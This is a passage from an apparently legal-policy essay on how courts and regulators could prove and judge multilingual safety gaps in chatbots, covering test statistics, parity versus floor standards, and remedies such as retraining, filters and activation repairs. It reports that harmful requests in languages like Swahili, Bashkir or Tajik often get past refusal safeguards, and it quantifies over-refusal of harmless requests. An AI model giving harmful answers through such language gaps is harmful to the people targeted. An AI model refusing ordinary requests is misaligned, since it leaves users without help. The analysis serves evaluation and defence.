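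The draft also warns that a trial that is bad at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. A poor test can therefore help a company that wants to prove similarity. A deployer could fill its test with crude requests that any chatbot refuses in any language, and the test would show no gap however many it used. One way to check for this is to give the same requests to a model known to be weak in Swahili. If the test finds no gap there either, its result for the deployer's chatbot is very weak evidence of similarity.

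### Testing twelve languages at once

If a regulator tests a chatbot in 12 languages that are all exactly as safe as English, each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. For 12 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

The actual figure would probably be somewhat lower, since all 12 comparisons use the same English results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example with six comparisons. The chance of a false alarm would be 26% if the comparisons were independent, but it was about 19% in a simulation with shared questions.

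Holm's method is a common correction. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. In the Llama test, Swahili, Bengali, Hindi and Yoruba all remain significant, though the third-smallest p-value, 0.0156, is only just below its limit of 0.0167. The correction has to count every language tested. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applies it to all the comparisons, not just those a user might prefer to report.

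The correction matters less to the Swahili speaker in the invented case. The lawyer focused on Swahili because the client's conversation was in Swahili, not because a search of 12 languages showed it had the worst result. But a regulator that picks out Swahili only because it came last should retest it with new requests before acting.

A deployer faces the opposite difficulty if it must show that its safeguard is adequate in all 12 languages. A test with 80% power fails an adequate safeguard one time in five. If the tests were independent, a safeguard that was adequate in all 12 languages would pass every test only about 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, the deployer would need nearly 1,400 requests per language instead of 600. A regulator that requires a pass in every language should expect to fail some good chatbots unless the tests are very large.

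### Ten answers to one request

Sending 30 requests ten times each gives a tester less information than sending 300 different requests. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, but those answers are still related. If it always refuses a certain request, sending that request nine more times adds no information about how it handles others.

Kaur gives a standard approximation for how much independent evidence related answers provide:

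effective number = total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of answers per request and ρ is how similar those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 answers give about as much information as 55 separate requests. A clean result would then rule out a rate of roughly 5% rather than 1%. This is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends models designed for related answers when the difference matters.

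Translations of the same request are also related, so they provide less information than separate requests would. Miller examined a mathematics test with 250 problems in ten languages. Accounting for the connection between translations made the margin of error for Anthropic's models 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. The same issue affects the main result of the Llama test. Gaikwad compared 35 failures in 375 requests across the five other languages with none in 75 in English, and got a p-value of 0.0013. But the 375 were the same 75 requests translated into five languages. If largely the same requests failed in every language, the five languages together would be only slightly stronger evidence than Swahili alone.

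Sending the same request more than once is still useful. If a request gets a harmful answer one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, while ten attempts will catch it about 65% of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single answers from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority result from 20 answers for 92.5% of requests. One answer per request is therefore usually enough to estimate an overall rate, and a tester with money to spare should generally spend it on more requests first. But the court needs many repeated answers to the exact words that the Swahili speaker typed.

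Companies should also state whether they counted requests or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's old report on Claude 2. The model answered each of 328 requests five times, and Anthropic found a problem with four of the requests. Readers can calculate a rate of 1.2% per request, but they can't calculate the rate per answer because the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. The rate per answer would have been more relevant to users, since they receive individual answers.

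### The rate in a test and harm in use

The test contains only harmful requests, so the unsafe-response rate of 10.7% for Swahili applies only to conversations that include one. If 200 of a deployer's 100,000 monthly conversations in Swahili included a harmful request, about 21 of them would get a harmful answer at that rate.

Even this assumes that real harmful requests resemble the test. In Swahili, Llama failed on 4% of ordinary requests and 24% of "contextual" ones, which come with a passage of background text. The overall rate was 10.7% because the test had twice as many ordinary requests as contextual ones. It would be 14% if contextual requests made up half of real harmful requests, and 6% if they made up a tenth.

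*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a test from its performance on a wider set of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider set because the test includes only some of those questions. A deployer's claim to a court will nearly always be about the wider set. Performance in real use may differ even more, since users' requests are not drawn from that set. When Kaur compared two widely used English test sets with 9,089 real user messages, the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Most of those messages were ordinary questions, so the comparison does not establish how well the tests represent real attackers. But without some evidence linking the test to actual use, even a perfect score does not establish an upper limit on how often the product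 causes harm.

### Languages with few testers

A test in a small language such as Igala needs as many requests as one in Swahili because, as Kaye and Stern point out, the size of a population usually has little effect on the precision of a sample. Deployers will object that they cannot write hundreds of good requests in every small language. The difficulty is finding people to write the requests and check the answers.

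One response is to pool related languages. A deployer that tests 75 requests in each of four languages without a failure has 300 in total, and might claim a failure rate below 1%. At best, that claim holds for the average, since one language could have a failure rate of 4% and the other three zero. If the requests are translations of one another, even the claim about the average is too strong. Pooling is more useful for finding a problem common to several languages than for showing that the safeguard is adequate in each.

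Statistical models can use evidence from related languages without treating them as identical. NIST recommends a family of models that often give more precise estimates but require extra assumptions. Winkler and colleagues (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people should use what they already know when a study finds no events. Suppose the deployer counts the evidence from related languages as 100 extra requests. If one of those 100 failed, 75 Igala requests with no failures would put the failure rate below about 1.7% with 95% probability. If five failed, the limit would be about 5.2%, which is higher than the 4% limit from the Igala results alone. The method is fair only if the deployer chooses the related languages, and how much they count, before it sees the results. The deployer should also report the Igala results separately.

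A few skilled Igala speakers trying to break a safeguard may sometimes be more useful than a long list of test requests. In an illustration by Kaur, a red team breaks 90% of weak safeguards but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a safeguard, the odds that it is weak fall ninefold. The deployer would first have to measure those two percentages on other models. It would also have to count each campaign as one trial, even if the team sent hundreds of messages, because each message builds on the last.

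If none of this is feasible, the deployer should admit that it doesn't know. The European Medicines Agency likewise says that when a trial cannot be made large enough, the company should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate its claim to the expected standard, rather than invent a margin it can meet. A deployer that found no failures in 75 Igala test requests could claim a failure rate below about 4% on similar requests, but should not describe the chatbot as equally safe in every language.

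## Equal to English or above a fixed minimum

Once a deployer has measured its unsafe-response rate in Swahili, someone has to decide whether the rate is good enough. Under a parity standard, a language passes if the safeguard works about as well in that language as in English. Under a floor, it passes if the unsafe-response rate stays below a stated level, whatever the rate in English. (The floor is a minimum level of protection, which makes it a maximum for the unsafe-response rate.)

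### Four invented products

Suppose a regulator sets the minimum standard at an unsafe-response rate of no more than 2%, and treats a language as equal to English if its rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the English rate.

| Product | English | Swahili | Parity | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | Passes | Both languages fail |
| B | 0.1% | 1% | Fails | Both pass |
| C | 4% | 1% | Passes | Only Swahili passes |
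| D, before a change | 1% | 4% | Fails | Only English passes |
| D, after the change | 4% | 4% | Passes | Both fail |

A Swahili speaker is five times as likely to get a harmful answer from product A as from product B, yet A passes the parity test and B fails it. B's result also depends on how the regulator measures the gap. B's failure rate is 0.1% in English and 1% in Swahili. The difference of 0.9 percentage points would fit within a two-point margin, but the Swahili rate is ten times the English rate. Ratios reveal gaps better when failures are rare, but they are unstable when the English rate is near zero. One more failure in every 1,000 English requests would double B's English rate and halve the ratio to five.

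Product C resembles the models that are least safe in English. It passes because the test only measures whether a product is less safe in other languages than in English, but its English-speaking users have good reason to complain.

The deployer of product D achieved parity by weakening its English safeguard, which helped nobody. This has happened with other kinds of equality. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, because the closure applied to Black and white residents alike.

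### The case for parity

The argument for parity is that two people who make the same request to the same product should get the same protection, whatever language they write in. The main objection is that testing and repairing a safeguard can cost as much for 500 users as for five million, and under Judge Hand's formula, a company would not have to spend the same on both. A supporter of parity could reply that a company that sells to the 500 has chosen to take them on as customers.

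Requiring other languages to match English also assumes that the English result shows what the company can achieve. A court can then take its benchmark from the company's own records instead of inventing a number. But a good English result shows only what the company can do with English data and English-speaking testers.

Parity with English also depends less on how hard the test is than a fixed minimum does. A chatbot with unsafe-response rates of 1% in English and 2% in Swahili on plain requests might have rates of 10% and 20% on elaborate attacks. The Swahili rate is double the English rate in both tests, but if the fixed standard allows at most 2% unsafe responses, the chatbot would meet it in Swahili on the plain requests and miss it badly on the elaborate attacks.

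Instead of comparing each language with English, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* proposes that testers report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a headline result. The paper notes that chance alone can produce such a gap. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and testers use 100 cases per language, the gap between the best and worst results will average 9.2 points. With 400 cases per language, the average is still 4.6 points. The paper therefore recommends also reporting the gap expected by chance. Choosing English as the comparison in advance avoids much of this problem.

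Parity can even count an improvement as a decline. In the same paper's hate-speech test, a small filter called Qwen3Guard scored 0.73 in English and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, while PolyGuard scored 0.87 and 0.54. PolyGuard scored at least as high in all 11 languages, but the gap between its best and worst languages was much wider, so a deployer that switched to it would do worse on parity.

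### The case for a floor

The argument for a fixed minimum is that a harmful answer injures the person who receives it, whether or not English speakers get better answers. The risk to Swahili speakers therefore depends on how often the system gives harmful answers in Swahili. Above some level, that risk is unacceptable even if it is just as high in every other language.

Someone still has to choose the minimum. A jury could do so after hearing one case, but another jury might choose differently, and none of the regulators' rules described earlier contains a figure. A regulator that set a figure would also have to specify the test, since a company could otherwise meet the minimum by testing its safeguard on easy requests.

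The acceptable rate of unsafe responses probably differs by kind of harm. A rate of 2% may be tolerable for insulting jokes and far too high for instructions on suicide. A single limit for all requests can hide a high rate for the most serious harms. Suppose 90% of the requests in a test concern minor harms, with an unsafe-response rate of 0.5%, and 10% concern self-harm, with a rate of 12%. The overall rate is 1.65%, so the chatbot meets a 2% limit.

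The best objection to a fixed minimum is that it gives companies no reason to do better once they meet it. The deployer of product B could leave its Swahili safeguard ten times worse than its English one, even if fixing it would cost little.

For misuse by translation, though, a fixed minimum is clearly the better standard. Parity between languages does not protect the fraud victim in Ohio if the chatbot will help the attacker in any of them.

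### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters offer a useful precedent from medicine. These devices, usually clipped to a finger, shine light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, manufacturers had calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people.

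Roots Community Health Center's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed by a clinic in Oakland, California, reports that when a pulse oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% about 11.5% of the time for Black patients and 3.6% of the time for white patients. If Black patients accounted for 15% of such readings, the overall rate would be about 4.8%, which would hide most of the problem for Black patients.

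The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers include at least two people with dark skin in their studies, or 15% of the participants if that was more. Many companies may not have done even this. A study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, summarised in Sleep Review, searched the FDA's clearance documents for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the documents since 2016 contained any of them. A company could have included people with dark skin without mentioning it there, but the result suggests that a voluntary recommendation is a weak way to obtain this kind of evidence.

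The FDA warned the public about the devices' limitations in 2021 and proposed a much stricter test in January 2025. In FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, the agency recommends at least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. Testers would compare the device's readings with blood samples at least 3,000 times. The device should then meet both of these standards:

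- Its typical error over all participants (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) is below 3 percentage points.
- Its average error differs between skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 points when the true oxygen level is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.

A similar comparison uses skin colour as measured by an instrument. The manufacturer must show with statistical confidence that the device meets each limit, much as in a non-inferiority test.

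This looks like a floor combined with parity, but the limit on typical error applies to everyone together, so it does not guarantee a minimum for each group. Suppose the typical error is 4 points for the quarter of participants with the darkest skin and 2 points for everyone else. The overall figure is

√(0.25 × 4² + 0.75 × 2²) ≈ 2.6,

which is below 3. If the errors fall equally above and below the true value, the average error is zero in every group, so the device also passes the parity test. The draft asks for graphs coded by skin tone, which should reveal the problem, but a regulator writing a similar rule for chatbots should apply the floor to each language separately.

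Nearly six years after the 2020 study, the FDA has not finalised its guidance on the new test. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalising it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version would only be a recommendation.

### The oximeter lawsuits

The Oakland clinic sued manufacturers and retailers in November 2023. In its complaint, it argued for parity, saying that people with darker skin are "no less entitled to accurate readings", and asked the companies to disclose the problem if they could not fix it. But in an earlier letter to manufacturers, the clinic had based its first legal claim on misleading labels (Roots Community Health Center, 2023). A court could accept that claim without deciding that a device must work equally well for everyone.

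Medtronic, a leading supplier to hospitals, settled in October 2024. It agreed to give its California hospital customers labels and brochures about the possible errors, according to Roots Community Health. MedTech Dive reported that the companies did not disclose the full terms. Three companies that sell to consumers also settled, and the case continued against others.

In a separate case, plaintiffs accused Apple of consumer fraud and breach of warranty over the oxygen sensor in its watch, as Stanford Law School's *New complaint shows potential trouble for companies selling wearable pulse oximeters* (2023) describes. A federal judge in New York dismissed their claims in August 2023 because they had not specified when Apple misrepresented the sensor, according to *Apple Beats Suit Over Watch's Oxygen Readings On Dark Skin* (Kim, 2023).

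Neither the settlements nor the Apple ruling established a right to equal accuracy. They show how easily a dispute about unequal performance becomes a dispute about labels. A warning label would help a Swahili speaker much less than it helps a doctor, who can respond by ordering a blood test.

### Using both standards

The most sensible rule for chatbots is probably to require safeguards in every language served to meet a fixed minimum for each serious kind of harm. If the safeguards in a language met these minimums but were still clearly worse than those in English, the deployer would have to explain why it had not reduced the gap. It could not satisfy this requirement by weakening the English safeguards.

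Under this approach, product A fails despite its perfect parity. Product B meets the minimum, but its deployer has to explain the tenfold difference. Product C's deployer must fix its English safeguard. Product D's deployer gains nothing by weakening its English safeguard.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can also treat people unequally by refusing too often in some languages. A Swahili speaker who asks how to help a suicidal friend and is refused gets worse service than an English speaker who gets a useful answer. Such a refusal usually does less harm than a dangerous answer, but the problem affects many more people.

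Suppose again that 200 of a deployer's 100,000 monthly Swahili conversations contain a harmful request. A stricter filter cuts the unsafe-response rate from 6% to 1%, but raises refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 8%. Each month, it prevents 10 harmful answers and refuses about 4,990 more harmless requests. This may be worthwhile if the 10 answers concern suicide, but probably not if they are offensive jokes.

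A safeguard can wrongly flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones in the same language. In the tests in *Harm Is Behavioural*, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of the subtle hate speech in Arabic, compared with at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi. In Hindi, it flagged the smallest share of harmless messages, 56.7%, but missed 40.0% of the subtle hate speech. A report that covered only wrongly flagged messages would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. Two of the paper's three authors founded a company that sells harm-detection systems, but the argument for reporting both errors is sound regardless.

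### When language stands in for origin in US law

Requiring parity with English would have the most legal force if a gap between languages counted as discrimination. The main federal civil rights laws prohibit discrimination by race and national origin but do not list language, so a plaintiff has to show that language is a proxy for race or national origin.

Courts accept this argument only sometimes. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), four Supreme Court justices wrote that skill in a particular language might serve as a surrogate for race in some communities, but the Court upheld the exclusion of Spanish-speaking jurors. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a federal appeals court ruled against a bilingual worker fired for speaking Spanish, because he could have chosen to speak English. The court added that language might be as unchangeable as skin colour for someone who speaks only one. A person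 who writes only Swahili therefore has a better argument than the bilingual teenager who switches from English.

Even then, the law has to cover the chatbot. The federal public accommodations law applies to places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal judge held that it did not cover online chat rooms because they were not physical places. For the same reason, it probably would not cover most consumer chatbots.

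Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, such as many schools and hospitals. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court relied on Title VI to rule against a San Francisco school system that taught Chinese-speaking pupils in English without giving them language help. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot whose safeguard is weak in Swahili might face a similar complaint.

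Intentional discrimination would be hard to prove in the Swahili case, since the deployer probably neglected Swahili rather than targeting its speakers. A disparate-impact claim, in which the plaintiff argues that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without good reason, would fit better because it does not require proof of intent. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving tests, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations.

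That left enforcement largely to federal agencies, which have since scaled it back. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. Workers can still bring such claims against employers, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. A hiring chatbot that works badly in Swahili is therefore easier to challenge than a consumer chatbot with the same flaw.

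States can go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses of every kind and expressly protects people's "primary language". In a case like this one, however, the Swahili speaker would generally have to show intentional discrimination. The Act also does not require businesses to provide services in languages other than English unless another law does. The Swahili speaker could reply that the deployer already provides the service in Swahili, but in a more dangerous version.

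### The European approach

EU law is more promising. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public, which should include a consumer chatbot. It also covers indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Individuals can sue, and once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove there was none.

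*CHEZ* (2015) shows how the directive can apply to worse service. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up, out of reach, in a mainly Roma district, but at a normal height elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be discrimination and left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

The directive does not list language either. The Court treats it as one of several signs of ethnic origin, along with religion, culture and background. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), it held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and that a practice must disadvantage a particular ethnic group. This could be a serious obstacle for the Swahili speaker, because many ethnic groups across East Africa speak Swahili, often as a second language. A Somali speaker could probably link language to ethnic origin more easily.

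If the claimant succeeds in this, the deployer can still justify the gap by showing that it used appropriate and necessary means to pursue a legitimate aim. It might argue that it had too little Swahili data to do better, or that a stricter filter would have refused too many harmless requests. Test results would make either argument much more convincing.

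## Whether a better safeguard existed and would have prevented the harm

In most US negligence and design cases, a claimant who proves that a chatbot refuses too rarely in Swahili must also show that the provider knew or should have known about the risk (notice), that a better safeguard was available (feasibility), and that it would have stopped the answer that caused the harm (causation). The choice of alternative safeguard matters because a cheap one may be easy to prove feasible but not prevent most of the failures.

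### Notice

A company can't avoid notice of a risk by not reading the research. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, and expected them to follow scientific findings and test their own products. By that standard, chatbot companies have known since late 2023 that refusals can fail outside English. However, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. A deployer could cite this to argue that it had reason to think the risk was small.

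Researchers have tested Swahili since 2023, so the hypothetical deployer had notice about that language in particular. Dahir published a result for Somali itself in May 2026. Notice is harder to show for a language that nobody has tested.

Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to an existing test set and found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not its exact extent. Nobody could have predicted these figures, but by 2026 this kind of harm was well known.

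The deployer would argue that some models do worst in English, so it could not have known whether its model would do better or worse in an untested language. Although that is a reasonable excuse for not knowing the failure rate, it is a poor excuse for not testing, because ten requests would have been enough to reveal a failure rate of 92%.

### Showing that something better was available

The alternative safeguard generally must have been feasible when the company supplied the product. For a chatbot that changes every few months, the relevant product is probably the version the user talked to. If the deployer added a Swahili filter after the injury, US federal courts would not let the claimant use that as proof of fault, but they would usually admit it if the deployer disputed that the filter was feasible.

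The simplest alternative is a different model. *How I Aligned Your Model*, a paper from ETH Zurich, tested leading open models on translated requests in 59 languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% on average and refused 3.5% of closely matched harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the same unsafe rate but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. A deployer using a model that did much worse would have to explain why it did not switch. Good reasons might include price, the quality of the model's Swahili, or Qwen's 17.0% refusal rate on the paper's other set of harmless requests.

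### Safety training in more languages

The ETH Zurich team also retrained several small open models, and published separate Swahili results for the three in the table below. The team replaced the harmful words in harmful English requests with blanks so that other models would translate the rest. It then filled in the blanks in each language, using harmful words in some versions and harmless ones in others. This produced training material in 44 languages without a native speaker having to write it.

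| Model | Unsafe answers in Swahili | Harmless requests refused outside English | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 13.9% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 20.3% → 1.0% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% → 2.6% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

These are large improvements, and they extended to languages outside the training set. In 16 such languages, Llama's average unsafe-response rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1%. But not every model improved this much in every language. In Zulu, which was not in the training set, Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. In Amharic, which was in the training set, Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The loss in mathematics would affect every user, including English speakers, though a developer with more resources might avoid much of it. The refusals of harmless requests may be somewhat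 overstated, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

The team published its data and code in October 2026, so since then a developer can hardly claim that no Swahili material exists. If the case concerns a conversation in 2025, the claimant would need to point to an older method to show that a better safeguard existed.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) examined whether refusal training needs languages other than English. They took two Llama models that other people had modified to stop refusing, and trained them to refuse again. After training only in English, the larger model gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian. Training in 12 European languages reduced this to 1.5% without harming general knowledge. The comparison favours the multilingual training,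 which used twelve times as many examples. The paper also describes balanced training across the 12 languages as best for both models, but the smaller model's average unsafe rate was 3.5% after training in all 12 and 2.5% after training in English alone.

Other methods need less data or no training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) transfers a model's own behaviour in well-resourced languages to other languages, and reports gains in Swahili and Javanese without a loss of ability. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) changes a small part of the model directly, which helped most in low-resource languages and in the smallest models.

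A safeguard can make a model refuse too often if the developer rewards only safety. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small model only to satisfy a safety filter. It scored 100% for safety on one measure, but its refusal rate was 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpful answers and penalised refusals, the safety score was 98.1% and the refusal rate was 5.3%.

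### A cheap repair inside the model

Aziz and colleagues found that a model can detect the harm in a Swahili request without acting on it, so the developer may only need to make the model respond to a weaker signal. Their repair uses a small classifier that reads the model's activations once per request and scores the request's harmfulness. If the score is above a threshold, the method strengthens the signal that leads to refusal. Otherwise, it removes that signal. Setting the threshold for a new language took 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

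Over three models and six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. Answers took at most 2.2% longer on average. The results in Swahili varied widely:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 86.2% → 96.7% | 1.0% → 3.6% | 76% |
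| Qwen | 22.9% → 56.6% | 9.0% → 10.4% | 44% |
| Llama | 38.6% → 53.7% | 0.8% → 1.4% | 25% |

The last column is the rise in refusals divided by the share of harmful requests the model had failed to refuse before the repair. It matters because a claimant normally has to prove that the alternative would *more likely than not* have prevented the harm. The repair removed more than half of the failures only in Gemma, which had failed least often. A deployer using Llama could concede that the repair was cheap and still argue that it would probably have made no difference. The claimant would do better to propose retraining, which removed about 85% of unsafe Swahili answers in another test of Llama.

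The 64 local examples were important. When Aziz and colleagues set the threshold using only well-resourced languages, Llama refused 29.0% of harmful Swahili requests, fewer than before. About two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures happened for a different reason. The classifier had correctly identified the request as harmful, but the model answered it anyway.

Ivanova's results suggest that this kind of repair is least effective in the languages where compliance is highest without it. Adding the English refusal signal cut compliance from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

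### Filters built for many languages

A deployer can add a filter without changing the model, so adding one is often the most practical option. Several filters are free, but the number of languages a filter covers is a poor guide to how well it works in each.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 of them make up 94% of its training data. It has a strict setting, which blocks borderline requests, and a lenient one. On a test of toxic requests using the strict setting, the largest version had an F1 score of 92.1 in English and an average of 83.9 in 30 less prominent languages. On the lenient setting, the scores were 74.8 and 43.9. A deployer that chooses the lenient setting to avoid annoying English speakers may give up much more protection for speakers of the less prominent languages.

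In the hate-speech test in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, however, the strict setting made the smallest version of Qwen3Guard flag 78% to 85% of harmless messages in ten languages. These messages were designed to resemble hate speech, so the rate for ordinary conversation would be far lower. A larger filter is not always better either. On the lenient setting, the largest version missed 63.4% of subtle hate speech in Arabic, while the smallest missed 49.7%. PolyGuard did better in Arabic, but its 17 training languages do not include Swahili.

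In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe a much smaller filter. They grouped 100 languages by how similarly an existing language model represents them, then trained the filter on 13, including Swahili, hoping the training would carry over to the rest. The filter is over ten times as fast as large filters. The larger of its two versions scored an average of 86.3 in English and 83.9 in Hausa, which was not in the training data.

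Those averages hide a weakness on one of the six test sets, JailbreakBench, which has as many harmless requests as harmful ones. In Hausa, the smaller version of CREST, the only one released at the time, scored 66.4 on this set, slightly below the 66.7 that a filter would score by blocking everything. Bansal and Mishra also relied on machine translation for most of their tests outside English, and they report weaker results on material collected from real cultural settings.

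Translated training data can make a filter worse. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a filter for Singapore, was trained mainly on Singlish. When its developers added machine-translated Malay and Tamil to a version trained only on Singlish, its score on one Tamil test fell from 50.9 to 23.1. Translation instructions can also exclude some of the ways people write. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers Swahili and six other African languages, but its developers told the translation system to write Hindi only in its own script, not in Latin letters.

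A claimant's expert should test the proposed filter on harmful and harmless Swahili requests and report both results. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several filters had high precision in other languages only because they rarely flagged anything.

### Translating into English first

The deployer could also translate each Swahili message into English and run an English filter on the translation. Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful English requests and the translation preserves the harmful meaning 90% of the time. If the filter misses every request that loses its meaning in translation, it will catch about 86% of harmful Swahili requests. If the translation preserves the meaning only half the time, the filter will catch about 48%.

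This makes the option plausible for Swahili but poor for a language such as Tumbuka, where Google's translations were nearly worthless in the tests described earlier. A bad translation doesn't protect the user, because the chatbot still receives the original message and may interpret it correctly. It can also make an innocent phrase look alarming, causing the safeguard to block it. The deployer would pay for an extra step on every message, users would wait slightly longer, and their private conversations might pass through another company's system.

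### Declining to answer

The surest way to prevent the harmful answer would have been to stop the chatbot from answering in Swahili until someone had tested it in that language. Causation would be easy to prove, but a court would probably hesitate to require this safeguard because it would leave users without answers in Swahili until the testing was done.

The deployer in the example has 100,000 Swahili conversations a month, 200 of which contain a harmful request. If its chatbot responds unsafely to 6% of those requests, declining every Swahili conversation would prevent 12 harmful answers and turn away 99,800 harmless conversations, or about 8,300 for each harmful answer prevented. Some of those people would switch to English and get better protection but worse help. Others would go to another chatbot, possibly with weaker safeguards. African-language speakers already get poor service.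 *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of its harmless requests, and that answers missed the point more often in African languages than in English.

Declining seems reasonable for a few weeks while the deployer runs a test, or for a language with very few users and a very high failure rate. It is hard to defend as a permanent solution for Swahili when filters and retraining exist.

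### Replaying the conversation

General test results can only suggest whether an alternative safeguard would have stopped a particular answer. The best available evidence is a replay, in which an expert runs the conversation, up to and including the message that drew the harmful answer, through the exact model version, system prompt, filters and settings, if the deployer has kept them. The expert does this many times in Swahili and in a faithful English translation, with and without the proposed safeguard. People then label the answers without knowing which setup produced each one.

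The translation needs care, because a blunt English version of an indirect Swahili message would be easier to refuse. The expert could use the five-point scale that Zhang and colleagues gave their human reviewers, on which a 4 means that the core meaning and intent fully survive and a 5 means that the tone does too. The expert could also have someone else translate the English back into Swahili and test that version. If refusals are much more common than with the original Swahili, the wording probably matters more than the language.

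Suppose the replay gives these invented results, in refusals per 100 runs:

| Version | Original product | With an added filter |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 97 |
| Swahili | 40 | 85 |

The 56-point difference between the original English and Swahili results (95% confidence interval about 45 to 65 points) is far too large to be due to chance. In Swahili the product failed to refuse 60 times, and refusing at the English rate would have prevented at least 56 of those failures, or 93%. So a safeguard as good as the English one would very probably have refused this message.

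But the claimant also has to show that such a safeguard could exist in Swahili, which is why the second column matters. The filter only adds refusals, so it stopped 45 of the 60 failures, or 75%, which is well above the "more likely than not" threshold. If it had raised refusals from 40 to 60, it would have stopped only a third of the failures, and the claimant would probably lose on this point. At 70 refusals, it would have stopped exactly half. The English result with the filter, and further runs with a harmless version of the conversation, show whether the filter works by blocking almost everything.

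The replay has limits even when the expert does it well:

- It concerns one conversation, so it does not establish the language gap for Swahili generally or whether the deployer should have known about it.
- Some of the 60 failures may be nonsense rather than harmful answers, so the expert should count the two separately.
- It holds the earlier messages fixed. In English, the chatbot might have refused much sooner and the conversation might never have reached this point. Replaying each earlier turn helps, but nobody can know how the user would have replied to answers they never saw.

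### What the user would have done next

Even if the AI had been certain to refuse, the injury might still have happened. The user could have rephrased the question, switched to English, searched the web or acted without an answer.

A safeguard is much less likely to stop a user who keeps asking. If each attempt is independent, a user who asks five times has about an 18% chance of getting past a safeguard that refuses 96% of the time, and about a 56% chance of getting past one that refuses 85% of the time. The 85% filter might therefore have stopped a distressed person who asked once, but probably not a fraudster who kept trying. It may be possible to tell from the chat log which kind of user this was, for example if the chatbot had refused earlier and the user tried again.

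The deployer may also argue that the user's decision, or a criminal's, broke the chain of causation. US courts traditionally treated suicide this way, with exceptions that vary by state, and often treat crimes that the defendant could not foresee the same way. This argument is weaker here than in most cases because companies build refusal safeguards to guard against such decisions. A jury could still assign part of the fault to the user, which in many states reduces the damages.

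### Dividing responsibility

Responsibility should depend largely on who could have fixed the problem, and that depends on how the deployer gets its model.

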